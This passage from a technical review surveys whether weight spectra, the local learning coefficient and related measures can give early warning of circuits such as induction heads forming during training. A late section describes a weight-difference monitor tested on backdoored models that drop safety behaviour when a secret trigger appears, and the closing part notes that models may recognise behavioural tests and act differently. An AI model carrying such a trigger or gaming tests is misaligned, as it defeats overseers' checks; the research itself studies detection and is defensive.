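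A cleaner comparison would hold both the operation and the weight decay fixed. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, offers a way to do this. In 210 runs on modular addition, the boundary between memorising and generalising lay at a weight decay of about 0.016, and nearly every run generalised once weight decay reached about 0.1. Between those values, some networks generalise within the training budget and others with the same weight decay don't. Xu compared weight decays of 0 and 1.0, which are both outside this range. The boundary would have to be found again for Xu's networks, since Verma's estimates for other architectures ranged from 0.014 to 0.051.

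### Choosing the gap and the window

Both the gap and the window varied across experiments. Xu used windows of 3 for Dyck and 5 for SCAN because there were too few checkpoints before grokking for longer windows, so the choice depended partly on when grokking occurred. In the theory, the important gap is the one with the largest ratio, which in the grokking runs is usually between the first and second values. Xu instead tracked the gap between the second and third, arguing that less stable directions respond faster to training.

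For the language models, Xu chose the ratio that correlated best with validation loss. In GPT-2 this was $\sigma_3/\sigma_4$, with a correlation of 0.87. The ratio from the smaller model, $\sigma_2/\sigma_3$, had the weakest correlation of those compared (0.21). Picking the best of several ratios and time lags inflates the correlation, so a fair test would apply the chosen ratio to a new run.

*Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* uses more seeds and an explicit rule, which triggers an alarm when the logarithm of $\lambda_2/\lambda_3$ rises fast enough. With a squared activation function, the alarm went off in all 15 networks that generalised and in none of 15 controls without weight decay. But it went off about 35 epochs after test accuracy reached 99 per cent. It could hardly have gone off early, because the rule excludes the first 100 epochs and test accuracy typically passed 50 per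 cent at epoch 102.

The rule was also fragile. With a window of 10, it raised alarms in all three controls but in only one of three networks that generalised. With the more common ReLU activation, it missed all 15 networks that generalised. Xu attributes these misses to ReLU networks' updates having one dominant direction instead of two.

### No circuit in the language-model runs

Xu trained the smaller language model four times on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories, and saved it every 200 steps. The ratio $\sigma_2/\sigma_3$ rose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, while the model made 70 to 80 per cent of its total improvement in validation loss. The ratio then collapsed around step 7,500. Its correlation with the loss ranged from 0.19 to 0.74 across the four runs. The length of the average update, a much simpler measure, correlated better with the loss in two of them.

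Whether the loss or the ratio changed first depended on the window length. With $W = 10$, the loss changed one checkpoint before the ratio, and with $W = 20$, the ratio changed one checkpoint before the loss. Xu attributes this to longer windows including more of the training history. It may instead result from how the windows are dated, because the paper identifies each window by its first update. If the analysis also dates windows that way, a longer window includes more updates from after its date, which would make the ratio appear to change earlier.

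In GPT-2, the ratio changed within 200 to 400 steps after Xu switched the training data. The learning-rate schedule changed at the same point, which alone could alter the updates. Xu acknowledges that, in this model, the method has no practical advantage over measuring validation loss.

Xu did not score any heads for induction in either model. The GPT-2 checkpoints start at step 13,800, and Xu suggests that many of the model's circuits had formed before then. The signal also seems to be global. Xu divided GPT-2's parameters into eight groups, including early attention layers, late feed-forward layers and layer normalisation, and the ratio correlated with the loss at 0.82 or above in every group.

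The closest link to a circuit comes from modular arithmetic. Xu nudged trained networks along the leading update directions and recorded which inputs were most affected. For addition, the response concentrated on frequencies 25 and 26, with up to 40 per cent of its power at one frequency, against 2 per cent if spread evenly. The addition algorithm uses waves of this kind. For subtraction, the leading directions were no more concentrated than the weaker ones. The test requires running the network and knowing which waves to look for. The directions were also not specific to any head. The largest share in one head was about 14 per cent, close to the 12.5 per cent expected if eight heads shared a direction equally.

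### Optimisers, checkpoint spacing and replication

The spectrum of updates depends on the optimiser. In a preliminary comparison on TinyStories, Xu found one dominant direction with Muon and two with AdamW, although both models reached a similar loss. The learning rates also differed, so the optimiser may not explain the whole difference. A threshold calibrated on one optimiser may still fail on another.

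The spacing of public checkpoints is a bigger obstacle to detecting induction heads. After step 1,000, a window of ten differences in Pythia covers 10,000 steps, many times longer than induction heads take to appear. Before then, the intervals between checkpoints roughly double each time, which creates gaps in the spectrum even without any learning. For example, the last three differences up to step 1,000 cover 128, 256 and 488 steps. If they were orthogonal and their lengths were proportional to those intervals, $\lambda_2/\lambda_3$ would be 4. Scaling every difference to the same length would remove this effect, but it wouldn't recover the detail lost between checkpoints.

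The retrained Pythia-160M is more suitable because ten differences between its checkpoints cover only 500 steps for most of the period when induction heads form. Researchers could apply the method to each head's QK product separately, so that the results don't mix heads or depend on an arbitrary choice of factors. They could then check whether the gap moves differently in heads that become induction heads than in other heads.

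A literature search found no independent replication of Xu's results. Verma cites them but tracks the similarity of attention patterns instead, partly because Xu's methods need full checkpoints. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) tests a different spectral measure, reports a false-positive rate with each lead time, and lists cases where its rule fails, such as some runs that train on half of the possible examples. Xu's grokking experiments on modular arithmetic also train on half, so they would be well suited to comparing the two methods.

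## The local learning coefficient and other measures that need data

Weights can change a great deal without affecting a model's predictions, and a weight spectrum reflects those changes as well as the ones that do affect predictions. The local learning coefficient (LLC) reflects only changes that affect the loss, so computing it requires text as well as weights. In one small language model, the LLC curve changes direction around the times when the two halves of the induction circuit form. But computing the LLC takes far more compute than testing the heads for induction, and the LLC doesn't show what has formed.

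### The volume of low-loss weights

Let $w^*$ be a model's weights at a checkpoint and $\ell(w)$ the average loss with weights $w$. Now take all the nearby weights whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ higher than at $w^*$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks towards zero, the volume of this region shrinks as

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\, \epsilon^{\lambda} \bigl(\log(1/\epsilon)\bigr)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC, and the constants $c$ and $m$ matter much less. If $m$ is 1, halving $\epsilon$ divides the volume by $2^\lambda$.

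With two weights and a loss of $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the region is a disc with an area proportional to $\epsilon$, so $\lambda$ is 1. With a loss of $(w_1 + w_2)^2$, only the sum of the weights matters, so the region is a strip with a width proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, and $\lambda$ is 1/2. In simple cases like these, each independent direction adds 1/2 to $\lambda$ if the loss rises quadratically along it, 1/4 if it rises with the fourth power, and nothing if the loss stays constant.

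A low LLC therefore means that the weights can change in many ways without making the model worse, which researchers interpret as a simpler solution. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) connects this to data compression by proving that a code can transmit a model and then the data with an overhead that grows by about $\lambda$ bits each time the number of samples doubles.

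Nobody can measure this volume directly in a network with millions of weights. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced an estimator that takes a random walk around $w^*$. Each step combines a move down the loss gradient, a pull back towards $w^*$ and random noise. The estimate is the average rise in loss along the walk, multiplied by a constant:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\bigr), \qquad p(w) \propto \exp\Bigl(-n\beta\,\ell_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\Bigr).$$

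Here $\ell_n$ is the loss on $n$ samples, $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss guides the walk, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the pull back to $w^*$.

Researchers have to tune both constants and the step size. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways that poor settings spoil the estimate: it diverges if the gradient term is too large, it doesn't settle before the walk ends if the steps are too small, and it comes out too low if the pull is so weak that the walk escapes to weights with a lower loss. Settings that work at the end of training can also fail at earlier checkpoints. The theory assumes that $w^*$ is a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training.

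The estimate also depends on something the exact LLC ignores, namely how steeply the loss rises. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give a formula for a quadratic loss. In the notation used here, a direction with curvature $\mu$ contributes

$$\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{n\beta\mu}{n\beta\mu + \gamma}.$$

Hoogland and colleagues give about 21.7 for $n\beta$ and 100 for $\gamma$ in their small language model. With these values, a quadratic direction with a curvature of 4.6 would contribute only 1/4 to the estimated LLC, the same as an exact fourth-power direction. The estimate can therefore fall just because the loss has become flatter, even if the data still constrain as many directions as before.

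### Stages of training in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout the training of a two-layer attention-only transformer with about 3 million parameters. They treated plateaus in the LLC curve as boundaries between training stages, then looked for changes in the model's structure and behaviour during each stage.

| Training steps | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | the model learns which token usually follows the current one |
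| 900 to 6,500 | it starts to use token positions and learns common short phrases |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | previous-token heads strengthen, and the LLC falls |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | prefix matching rises in two induction heads, and in-context learning improves |
| after 17,000 | no major change found |

Hoogland and colleagues found the stage boundaries using only the LLC, with no test for induction. This is an advantage over the progress measures for modular addition, which Nanda and colleagues could define only after they had decoded the algorithm. Other training runs gave similar stages. But Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes to produce their own plateaus, so a single new head in a bigger model might not produce one. They also couldn't fully explain why the LLC fell while the previous-token heads were strengthening.

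The LLC gave little advance warning here because its stages coincide with the changes it would have to predict. Finding a plateau also requires later checkpoints, since a slope near zero marks a boundary between stages only if the curve then starts to move again.

A measure computed from weights did better in the same model. The heads that would become the previous-token and induction heads began to compose during the second stage, which ended 2,000 steps before the stage in which prefix matching rose. Hoogland and colleagues say this preceded any measurable change in outputs or attention patterns, although some first-layer heads were already attending slightly more to the previous token. Widely spaced checkpoints could have hidden a similar lead in the two Pythia models that Li studied. In both cases, the researchers followed heads they already knew would join the circuit, so the results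 don't show how many other pairs of heads began to compose at the same time.

### The coefficient of a single head

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) restricted the estimate to one head at a time, so the random walk changes only that head's weights. They applied this to the same kind of two-layer model and sorted the heads into four types: previous-token, current-token, induction and "multigram". Multigram heads help predict common groups of three or four tokens, which need not be next to each other.

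The heads' curves started similar and diverged during training. Wang and colleagues grouped the curves with a standard clustering algorithm, and the groups matched the four types of head. The two induction heads ended with lower values than the second-layer multigram heads. This makes sense if the LLC measures complexity, because induction is one simple rule while a multigram head memorises many separate phrases. Second-layer heads that had memorised more multigrams also tended to have higher values.

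A low local learning coefficient doesn't identify an induction head, since a head that matches brackets can also follow a simple rule. Recomputing the coefficient on different data helps distinguish them. When Wang and colleagues used computer code, which often repeats variable names and syntax, the multigram heads' weights now mattered much less to the loss than the induction heads' weights did. The two induction heads had almost the same coefficient on ordinary training text, but one had a much higher coefficient on code. When the team removed that head, the predictions that got worse often involved punctuation and special characters.

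Wang and colleagues found another circuit by using text generated by a one-layer model, which can predict only simpler multigrams. The first-layer multigram heads began to lose information about this text around the time previous-token heads strengthened. The researchers took this as evidence that the multigram heads had started to work with second-layer heads on more complex multigrams, and they supported the conclusion with other interpretability methods. A single head's weight spectrum could not have shown this, because the spectrum doesn't depend on which text the head processes.

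These results show that the restricted LLC can distinguish kinds of head, but not that it can predict which kind a head will become, because the clustering used curves from the whole of training and the curves were similar at the start. Wang and colleagues also caution that nobody knows the true LLC of a transformer, and they trust the order of their estimates more than the values.

Later work uses the same small model. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) measures susceptibilities, which describe how parts of a model respond to small changes in the data. The induction circuit is one of the main patterns in these measurements. *Patterning* (2026) aims to change the LLC rather than just measure it. Among solutions with equal loss, Bayesian inference favours the one with the lowest LLC, so changing the coefficient can change which algorithm the model learns.

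### Billion-parameter models

Urdshals and colleagues estimated the LLC across checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The true values were unknown, so they compared the estimates with how much they could compress each checkpoint before its loss rose by a set amount. Models with higher LLCs were harder to compress. The match was closest for quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, and the LLC was linearly related to the number of bits over much of training. The match was less close for factorisation, which is closer to lowering the rank.

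Ji and colleagues are more sceptical of the sampling at this scale. In Pythia-1B, they found that the usual settings let the random walk change each weight by several times its own size, which alters the model's predictions. A pull strong enough to prevent this makes the estimate depend almost entirely on the pull. This can be true even though the estimate matches compressibility. Quantisation also disturbs every weight, so the match may show that the estimate measures how well a model withstands disturbance, not that it equals the exact LLC.

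Ji and colleagues therefore measured curvature directly for all 128 heads and 16 feed-forward layers of Pythia-1B, at all 154 checkpoints. They compared it with a circuit for closing nested brackets, which they had identified by intervening on the model. When a component's total curvature changed between checkpoints, the effect of removing it tended to change too, with a median rank correlation of 0.51. Most of this correlation came from a trend across the whole model, so it does little to identify which component was changing. A count of the tightly constrained directions was more specific to each component, but it did not track the growth of the circuit's components once they had formed. The test also used a skill that Pythia-1B learns gradually and only in part, ending at 59.5 per cent accuracy. A skill learned suddenly, such as induction, might be easier to detect.

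### An exact link to rank

For one simple kind of network, the learning coefficient is a known function of rank. The network multiplies its input by a matrix $A$ and then by a matrix $B$, with no nonlinear step. The correct output is a fixed linear map of rank $r$ plus random noise. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) credits Aoyagi and Watanabe (2005) with solving this for every combination of layer sizes and true rank. With $n$ inputs, $n$ hidden units and $n$ outputs, their result simplifies to

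$$\lambda = \frac{(n+r)(3n-r)}{8},$$

plus 1/8 if $3n + r$ is odd. For three units in each layer:

| True rank | Calculation | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3 × 9 + 1) / 8 | 3.5 |
| 1 | (4 × 8) / 8 | 4 |
| 2 | (5 × 7 + 1) / 8 | 4.5 |
| 3 | (6 × 6) / 8 | 4.5 |

The network has 18 weights, but at rank 3 the data determine only the nine entries of the product $BA$. In the other nine directions, changes to $A$ and $B$ cancel out. Each entry of $BA$ adds 1/2 to the coefficient, so it is 4.5. It would be 9 if the data determined all 18 weights. The same reasoning gives 6 for a network with three inputs, three hidden units, four outputs and a true rank of 3, which matches the value in *Learning under Singularity* (2024).

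In this network, the coefficient rises or stays level as the true rank increases. Saxe and colleagues showed that linear networks learn directions one after another, so we expect the coefficient to climb in steps during training. But the coefficient doesn't always determine the rank, since ranks 2 and 3 give the same value. It also doesn't measure how strong each direction is. Singular values of 3, 1 and 0.01 give the same coefficient as three equal ones, but a much lower effective rank.

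Researchers can check sampled estimates against these exact values. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) covers linear networks with more layers, where a similar formula allows the same check. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) points out that using the formula to find the rank is circular, because the formula needs the true rank as an input.

### How the link breaks

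The formula gives the lowest LLC among all the weights that produce the correct output, but other correct weights can have a higher one. Suppose the true rank is 0, so the correct output is zero apart from noise. If $A$ and $B$ are both zero, the LLC is 3.5. If $A$ is the identity matrix and $B$ is zero, every change to $B$ affects the output, and the LLC is 4.5. $BA$ is zero in both cases, so its spectrum can't distinguish them.

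The LLC depends on the data too. If the third input of a rank-3 network is always zero, the weights on that input don't affect the output, so the coefficient falls from 4.5 to 3 although the weights are the same. The LLC also depends on the singular vectors, because they determine which inputs a map uses. With the third input still always zero, Aoyagi and Watanabe's general formula gives 3 for a rank-one map that uses only the first input. It gives 2.5 for a map with the same singular values that uses only the third input, because that map always outputs zero on these data.

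Real attention heads are closer to this case than to one where every input direction is equally common, because their scores on text can be described with far fewer directions than their weights can. Directions that are rare in text would have little effect on the LLC, but they all count toward the effective rank of the weights.

Hoogland and colleagues saw rank and the LLC change at different times in a second model, which learned linear regression from examples in its context. Its embeddings began to lose singular values towards the end of a stage that ran from step 1,000 to step 40,000. The LLC fell markedly in the next two stages, while many of the gains in the model's final layer normalisation shrank to zero. Those gains are not part of any attention head, so the spectra of the QK and OV products would not have shown this change.

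### Sorting lists

Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, found that rank and the LLC fell together in a one-layer attention-only transformer that learned to sort ten different numbers between 0 and 50. They multiplied each QK and OV product by the embedding and unembedding matrices to get tables of how tokens affect one another, then added up the tables' ranks. Each head had 48 dimensions, so each table started with a rank of 48.

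With a single head, the model sorted perfectly by about step 100. Around step 1,000, the LLC and the summed rank both fell while accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. With two heads, the same fall happened as the heads divided the range of numbers between them, each copying different parts. Neither accuracy nor the main fall in loss would have shown this reorganisation.

The agreement depended on the training settings:

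| Training set-up | Summed rank | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| One or two heads, usual settings | falls near step 1,000 | falls near step 1,000 |
| Two heads, no layer normalisation | falls near step 100 | falls only after about step 27,000 |
| Two heads, no weight decay | stays constant | falls as the heads specialise |
| Two heads, errors added to the training lists | falls after about step 2,400 | doesn't fall |

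Without layer normalisation, the rank fell when the model's sorting accuracy was only 20 per cent, so the lower rank did not reflect a working solution. Without weight decay, the heads still divided up the numbers, but nothing completely removed the unused directions, and ordinary matrix rank counts even very weak directions. Effective rank might have registered the change.

Weight decay removes directions as the model simplifies, so the two measures can fall together without either one causing or predicting the other. A fall in the LLC isn't a general sign of circuit formation, because in a similar model that learned to compute a running total, the LLC rose and then levelled off without falling.

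### Rank measured from activations

Running the model on data also lets researchers count the directions in its activations. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), Li, Agrawal and colleagues ran checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Pythia on 15,000 text sequences. They collected the last layer's vector for the last token of each sequence and computed the effective rank of these vectors' covariance matrix from the entropy of its eigenvalues.

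Both families went through three phases. The rank collapsed while the learning rate was warming up. It then grew two- to threefold, as the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short phrases in the training text. Finally it fell again, while accuracy on trivia questions rose sharply. Intermediate layers showed the same phases.

In Pythia, the first induction heads appear before warm-up ends, which places them in or close to the first phase. But the phases don't depend on induction. Li and colleagues reproduced all three in a linear model with no attention heads. This required only that some classes be more common than others and that the model have fewer dimensions than classes. Both conditions also hold for tokens in a language model.

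*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) finds a sharper change in how Pythia-1.4B's hidden states evolve from layer to layer. Two measures jump together between steps 256 and 512. Prefix matching should start to rise at about step 400, so the jump could come slightly before induction or at the same time. The measures describe the deep layers as a whole, so the jump is hard to connect to particular heads.

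### Whether "at or before" is a lead

Xu measures output diversity for individual heads, which makes it easier to compare with induction. Xu examined ten induction heads from the final circuits of Pythia-1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. In all ten, output diversity was elevated at or before the checkpoint where the head passed the induction threshold. The lead was usually one or two checkpoints. Previous-token heads showed no lead, while attention sinks showed a lead of two to four checkpoints.

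"At or before" includes ties, which are not leads. In OLMoE, at least one of the final induction heads had already passed the threshold at the first available checkpoint, so any earlier rise could not be seen. Xu also uses different rules to date the two curves, with a high threshold for induction and no fixed threshold for output diversity. This difference alone can create an apparent lead.

High diversity can occur without learning. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports that the diversity of first-layer heads in Pythia models starts near 60, because random attention spreads over many tokens, and falls to between 2 and 30 by the end of training.

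The clearest example in Pythia-1B is also less tidy than its twelvefold lead suggests:

| Billions of tokens | Output diversity | Attention to the induction target, relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 6.29 | 48.1 | 171.8 |

Diversity halved just as the induction pattern began to appear, then rose again, so the first peak may come from something else the head was doing. The evidence for a link is better in heads that later left the circuit, where diversity rose and fell with the induction pattern. This shows that the two are related in those heads, but not that diversity comes first.

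In a smaller experiment in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, a 51-million-parameter model learned to retrieve a code word from earlier in a text. Four first-layer heads stood out by their output diversity at around step 800, when the model acquired the skill. This timing suggests that the measure gives no advance warning. However, it picked out the right heads without labels in six training runs that used different heads, so it could help to locate a circuit as it forms.

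### Comparing cost, timing and specificity

The LLC takes by far the most compute of these measures. For each checkpoint of the 3-million-parameter model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 random walks of 200 steps, with 100 sequences per step, which required computing gradients on 400,000 sequences. Estimating the LLC across the whole training run took about 200 hours on an A100 graphics processor. For some later runs, using fewer walks cut this to about two hours on Google's TPU chips. Xu's output diversity needs only 2,000 sequences per checkpoint and no gradients.

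Verma tested two measures that take less compute than the LLC in models that learn modular arithmetic. Computing them from attention patterns added about 3 per cent to training time. Across 11 checkpoints, one of them had a correlation of 0.46 with the LLC, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.20 to 0.82, so it could be a reasonable substitute or unrelated.

In the table, timing refers to when induction heads form.

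| Indicator | Inputs | Cost | Timing | Specific to induction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | text | none beyond training | bump during formation | no |
| Prefix-matching score | repeated random tokens | a few forward passes | defines the date | yes, for the attention pattern |
| Rank of a head's QK product | weights | one small decomposition per head | early fall, but too loosely dated to order | no |
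| K-composition | weights | one matrix product per pair of heads | same window in two Pythia models; earlier in a 3-million-parameter model | partly, if the heads are known |
| Heavy-tailed exponent | weights | one decomposition per matrix | not tested | no |
| Spectrum of weight changes | weights from several checkpoints | little computing, much storage | not tested | not shown |
| LLC of the whole model | weights and text | very high | stages coincide with formation | no |
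| LLC of one head | weights and text | very high, repeated for each head | curves separate as heads specialise | distinguishes head types in a small model |
| Output diversity of a head | 2,000 synthetic sequences | forward passes | at or before | no |
| Rank of final-layer activations | 15,000 text sequences | forward passes | falls during warm-up, then rises | no |

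## Whether weights alone could give early warning

A signal that changes before a circuit forms is useful as a warning only if someone can act on it. That requires a lead time longer than the interval between checkpoints, a known false alarm rate, and some indication of which mechanism will form. None of the weight-based measures described so far meets all three requirements for a circuit in a language model.

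Suppose a signal appears $L$ steps before a circuit forms and a monitor reads the weights every $\Delta$ steps. The monitor may detect the signal almost $\Delta$ steps late, so the guaranteed warning is only $L - \Delta$ steps. If the monitor waits for a second reading to confirm the first, this falls to $L - 2\Delta$. Induction heads form too early to allow much delay. In Pythia, prefix matching should start to rise at about step 400, so a signal could precede it by at most 400 steps.

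### How rare false alarms add up

The numbers in this example are invented. A model has 25 layers of 16 heads, and a monitor reads every head at 150 checkpoints. For a head that isn't forming the circuit, each reading has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm. The monitor takes 60,000 readings, so we should expect about 60 false alarms. If the readings are independent, 14 per cent of heads will raise at least one. If five heads become induction heads and the monitor catches all of them, only 1 alarm in 13 is correct.

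To keep the chance of any false alarm in the run below 5 per cent, the false-alarm rate per reading would have to be about 1 in 1.2 million. Requiring two alarms in a row would not be enough, because spectra change slowly and a head that is wrongly above the threshold at one checkpoint will often still be above it at the next. If false alarms were independent, two would coincide only once in a million readings, but if half of them repeat, about 30 remain.

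Measures of the link between two heads would produce more false alarms. This model has 76,800 pairs of heads in different layers, so the same 0.1 per cent rate would give about 77 at every checkpoint.

### The cost of reading every head

Calculating the spectra takes little compute. Pythia-1B has 128 heads, each with four factors that are 256 by 2,048 matrices (or the transpose). By standard operation counts, decomposing one factor takes about 1.1 billion arithmetic operations. For each of the QK and OV products, combining the factors into a 256 by 256 matrix and decomposing it adds about 0.4 billion. The spectra for all heads therefore take about 0.7 trillion operations, roughly as many as running the model on 350 tokens. Decomposing the full 2,048 by 2,048 products would take tens of times more.

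A single training step on 2.1 million tokens takes about 13,000 trillion operations. Computing every spectrum at every step would add about 0.005 per cent to that. Small decompositions use graphics processors inefficiently, but even if this made them take 100 times longer, they would add only about half a per cent to the training time. Computing K-composition for all 7,680 pairs of heads in different layers would take about four times as many operations as the spectra.

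Storage needn't limit the lead time either. The spectra contain 65,536 numbers per step, so keeping them for all 143,000 steps would take about 37 gigabytes, which is less space than 20 saved copies of the model at 16 bits per weight. A monitor running inside the training job could therefore read the weights far more often than checkpoints are normally saved.

When the circuit is already known, behavioural tests also need little compute, so low compute isn't a reason to prefer weight spectra. Testing every head for prefix matching on 100 sequences of 100 tokens would take less than 0.2 per cent of the arithmetic in one training step.

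### A forecast that uses no weights

For induction heads, a monitor has to beat a forecast that anyone can make before training starts. Aoyama and colleagues fitted their formula to 35 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Written in training steps $U$ instead of tokens, it is

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}},$$

where $B$ is the batch size and $C$ the context length. The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. This is a flattering measure, because both numbers include the batch size multiplied by the context length, which varies enormously between models. When the team predicted the step for models left out of the fit, the formula explained 77 to 93 per cent of the variance.

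They also repeated six set-ups with three random seeds, which shows how large the errors are in practice:

| Batch size | Context length | Predicted step | Average observed step | Typical variation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 16,000 | 20,300 | 15% |
| 16 | 256 | 6,800 | 6,700 | 16% |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,900 | 3,200 | 7% |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,900 | 2,900 | 2% |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,350 | 970 | 5% |
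| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 810 | 8% |

The formula's predictions are within about 10 per cent for three set-ups and off by 21 to 39 per cent for the others. Results vary less than that between seeds, and model size had no significant effect, so a small pilot model with the same batch size and context length might give a better forecast. A weight monitor would have to forecast better than both the formula and the pilot.

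Whether induction heads form at all depends on repetition in the data. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text and varied two properties. Frequency, $P_A$, is the share of positions where a token has already appeared in the context. Reliability, $P_B$, is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. Their fitted model puts the best prefix-matching score at 0.5 when

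$$P_B = 0.156\, P_A^{-0.378}.$$

If 10 per cent of tokens are repeats, for example, the same token has to follow both occurrences about 37 per cent of the time. Weaker induction heads can form below this threshold.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) points out that the timing formula predicts the same timing for every seed in a set-up, and instead forecasts each run separately. It also reports a spectral indicator that needed no labels, but failed a confirmation test. A weight monitor could still help by predicting which runs will be early or late and which heads will be involved.

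### Existing monitors

Verma tried to predict early in training whether a network learning modular arithmetic would generalise stably, never generalise, or generalise and then collapse, using measurements that needed little compute. The main ones were the similarity between the heads' attention patterns and the difference between their entropies, both of which require running the network on data. Verma trained classifiers on measurements from epoch 1,000 of 998 runs and tested them on 50 runs with new seeds and new amounts of weight decay.

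The better classifier had an AUC of 0.799. The AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. The result fell short of the 0.85 threshold Verma had set in advance, so Verma called the measurements correlational rather than predictive. The two most important inputs were the weight decay and the weight norm, neither of which requires data. In a single run, Verma also tracked the heavy-tailed exponent. It fell as the network began to generalise and stayed low through a much later collapse, so it would have given no separate warning of the collapse.

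Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) modeled training from weights alone in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*. They trained 40 networks with different seeds on each task, computed 14 statistics at each checkpoint, including the weight norm and the mean and variance of the singular values, and fitted a hidden Markov model to these statistics. In such a model, training moves between a few hidden states, each with its own typical statistics. The fitted model is used to estimate which state each checkpoint is probably in.

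On modular addition, the share of time a network spent in each state explained 97.7 per cent of the variance in when it generalised. Hu and colleagues say this isn't a forecast, because it uses the whole run. It is also partly circular. If one state mostly contains networks that have already generalised, the time spent there reveals when they did so. More promisingly, fast and slow networks took different paths soon after memorising the data. The fastest had a moderate drop in weight norm, while the slower ones had a smaller or larger drop. On ordinary image classification, all the runs took the same path, and the states explained almost none of the variation in timing.

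*PolyPythias* applied the method to ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes. Two of the 410-million-parameter runs left the usual sequence of states well before their benchmark scores dropped, which suggests that weight statistics can be used to detect an unstable run early. But a reliable forecast of final performance needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. The method also compares each run's statistics with those of other seeds, so it needs a set of reference runs.

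These states give no warning of induction heads, which had already started to form before the first change of state. That change came at about step 2,000 in the 160-million-parameter models and later at the other sizes. The statistics also combine all the weight matrices, so they can't be used to identify individual heads. *PolyPythias* suggests that early changes of state may be too similar across seeds to link them to circuits without intervening in training.

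*Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) fits a hidden Markov model to compressed weights instead of summary statistics. The weights come from separate classifiers trained on successive periods of a data stream, so the states show when the data changed, not when a circuit formed within one run.

### Reading what fine-tuning added

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, came closer to finding an unknown mechanism. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned version and decomposed the difference in each layer's attention output matrix and the last matrix of its feed-forward block. They treated the 20 strongest output directions from each matrix as candidates for newly learned behaviour.

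Zhong and Raghunathan then monitored activations. For each direction, the monitor records the highest and lowest cosine similarity with the activations seen so far, and it flags any input whose similarity falls outside this range. They tested it on models with backdoors, which drop their safety behaviour when a secret trigger appears in the prompt. The monitor flagged 93 to 100 per cent of triggered responses in eight of nine set-ups, with false-positive rates below 1 per cent. In the ninth it flagged 67 per cent, probably because the trigger words also appeared in the ordinary text used to set the normal range. For models trained to forget a topic, it flagged 36 to 95 per cent of responses to questions about that topic.

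If $n$ ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the latest one has a $1/n$ chance of being the highest on a given direction and the same chance of being the lowest. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about $2t/n$. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls below 1 per cent only after 256,000 inputs.

The method can choose its directions without examples of the trigger, but it needs a base model and live inputs. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned weights without subtracting a base model, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others. An earlier checkpoint could serve as the base during pretraining, but the weight difference would include everything the model had learned since that checkpoint. The monitor also detects a behaviour when the model uses it, after the model has learned it, so it doesn't show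 that the behaviour could be predicted.

A topic can be in the fine-tuning data even if no direction is found for it. Political content made up 2 to 4 per cent of the OLMo fine-tuning examples that Zhong and Raghunathan sampled, but none of the directions' descriptions mentioned politics.

| Method | What it detects or predicts | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Formula from Aoyama and colleagues | when induction heads start to form | batch size and context length |
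| Verma | whether a small network will keep generalising | attention patterns, training settings and many earlier runs |
| Hu and colleagues | different paths through training | weight statistics from many seeds |
| *PolyPythias* | unstable runs | weight statistics from many seeds |
| Zhong and Raghunathan | inputs that use a fine-tuned behaviour | base model, fine-tuned model and live activations |

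### For and against monitoring weights

The best reason to monitor weights is still that nobody has to choose test prompts. A model may also recognise a behavioural test and behave differently, but it can't respond to a spectrum calculation because it receives no input. This second advantage matters more late in training, when models are more capable, than when induction heads form.

There is also evidence that a mechanism can form before the ability it supports. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes masked language models in which attention to grammatical structure appeared before accuracy on a grammar test improved. In other models, circuits for recalling facts formed while factual knowledge was still on a plateau. Researchers found both by looking at attention rather than weights alone, but these findings show that there can be time for a warning.

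The main argument against early warning from weights alone is that researchers don't know what signature to look for when the mechanism is unknown, a problem the Fourier measures for modular addition share. Once researchers understand a circuit well enough to know its signature, they can often write a behavioural test for it too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that nearly all evidence for early warning, including the evidence for the local learning coefficient, comes from looking back through checkpoints after training.

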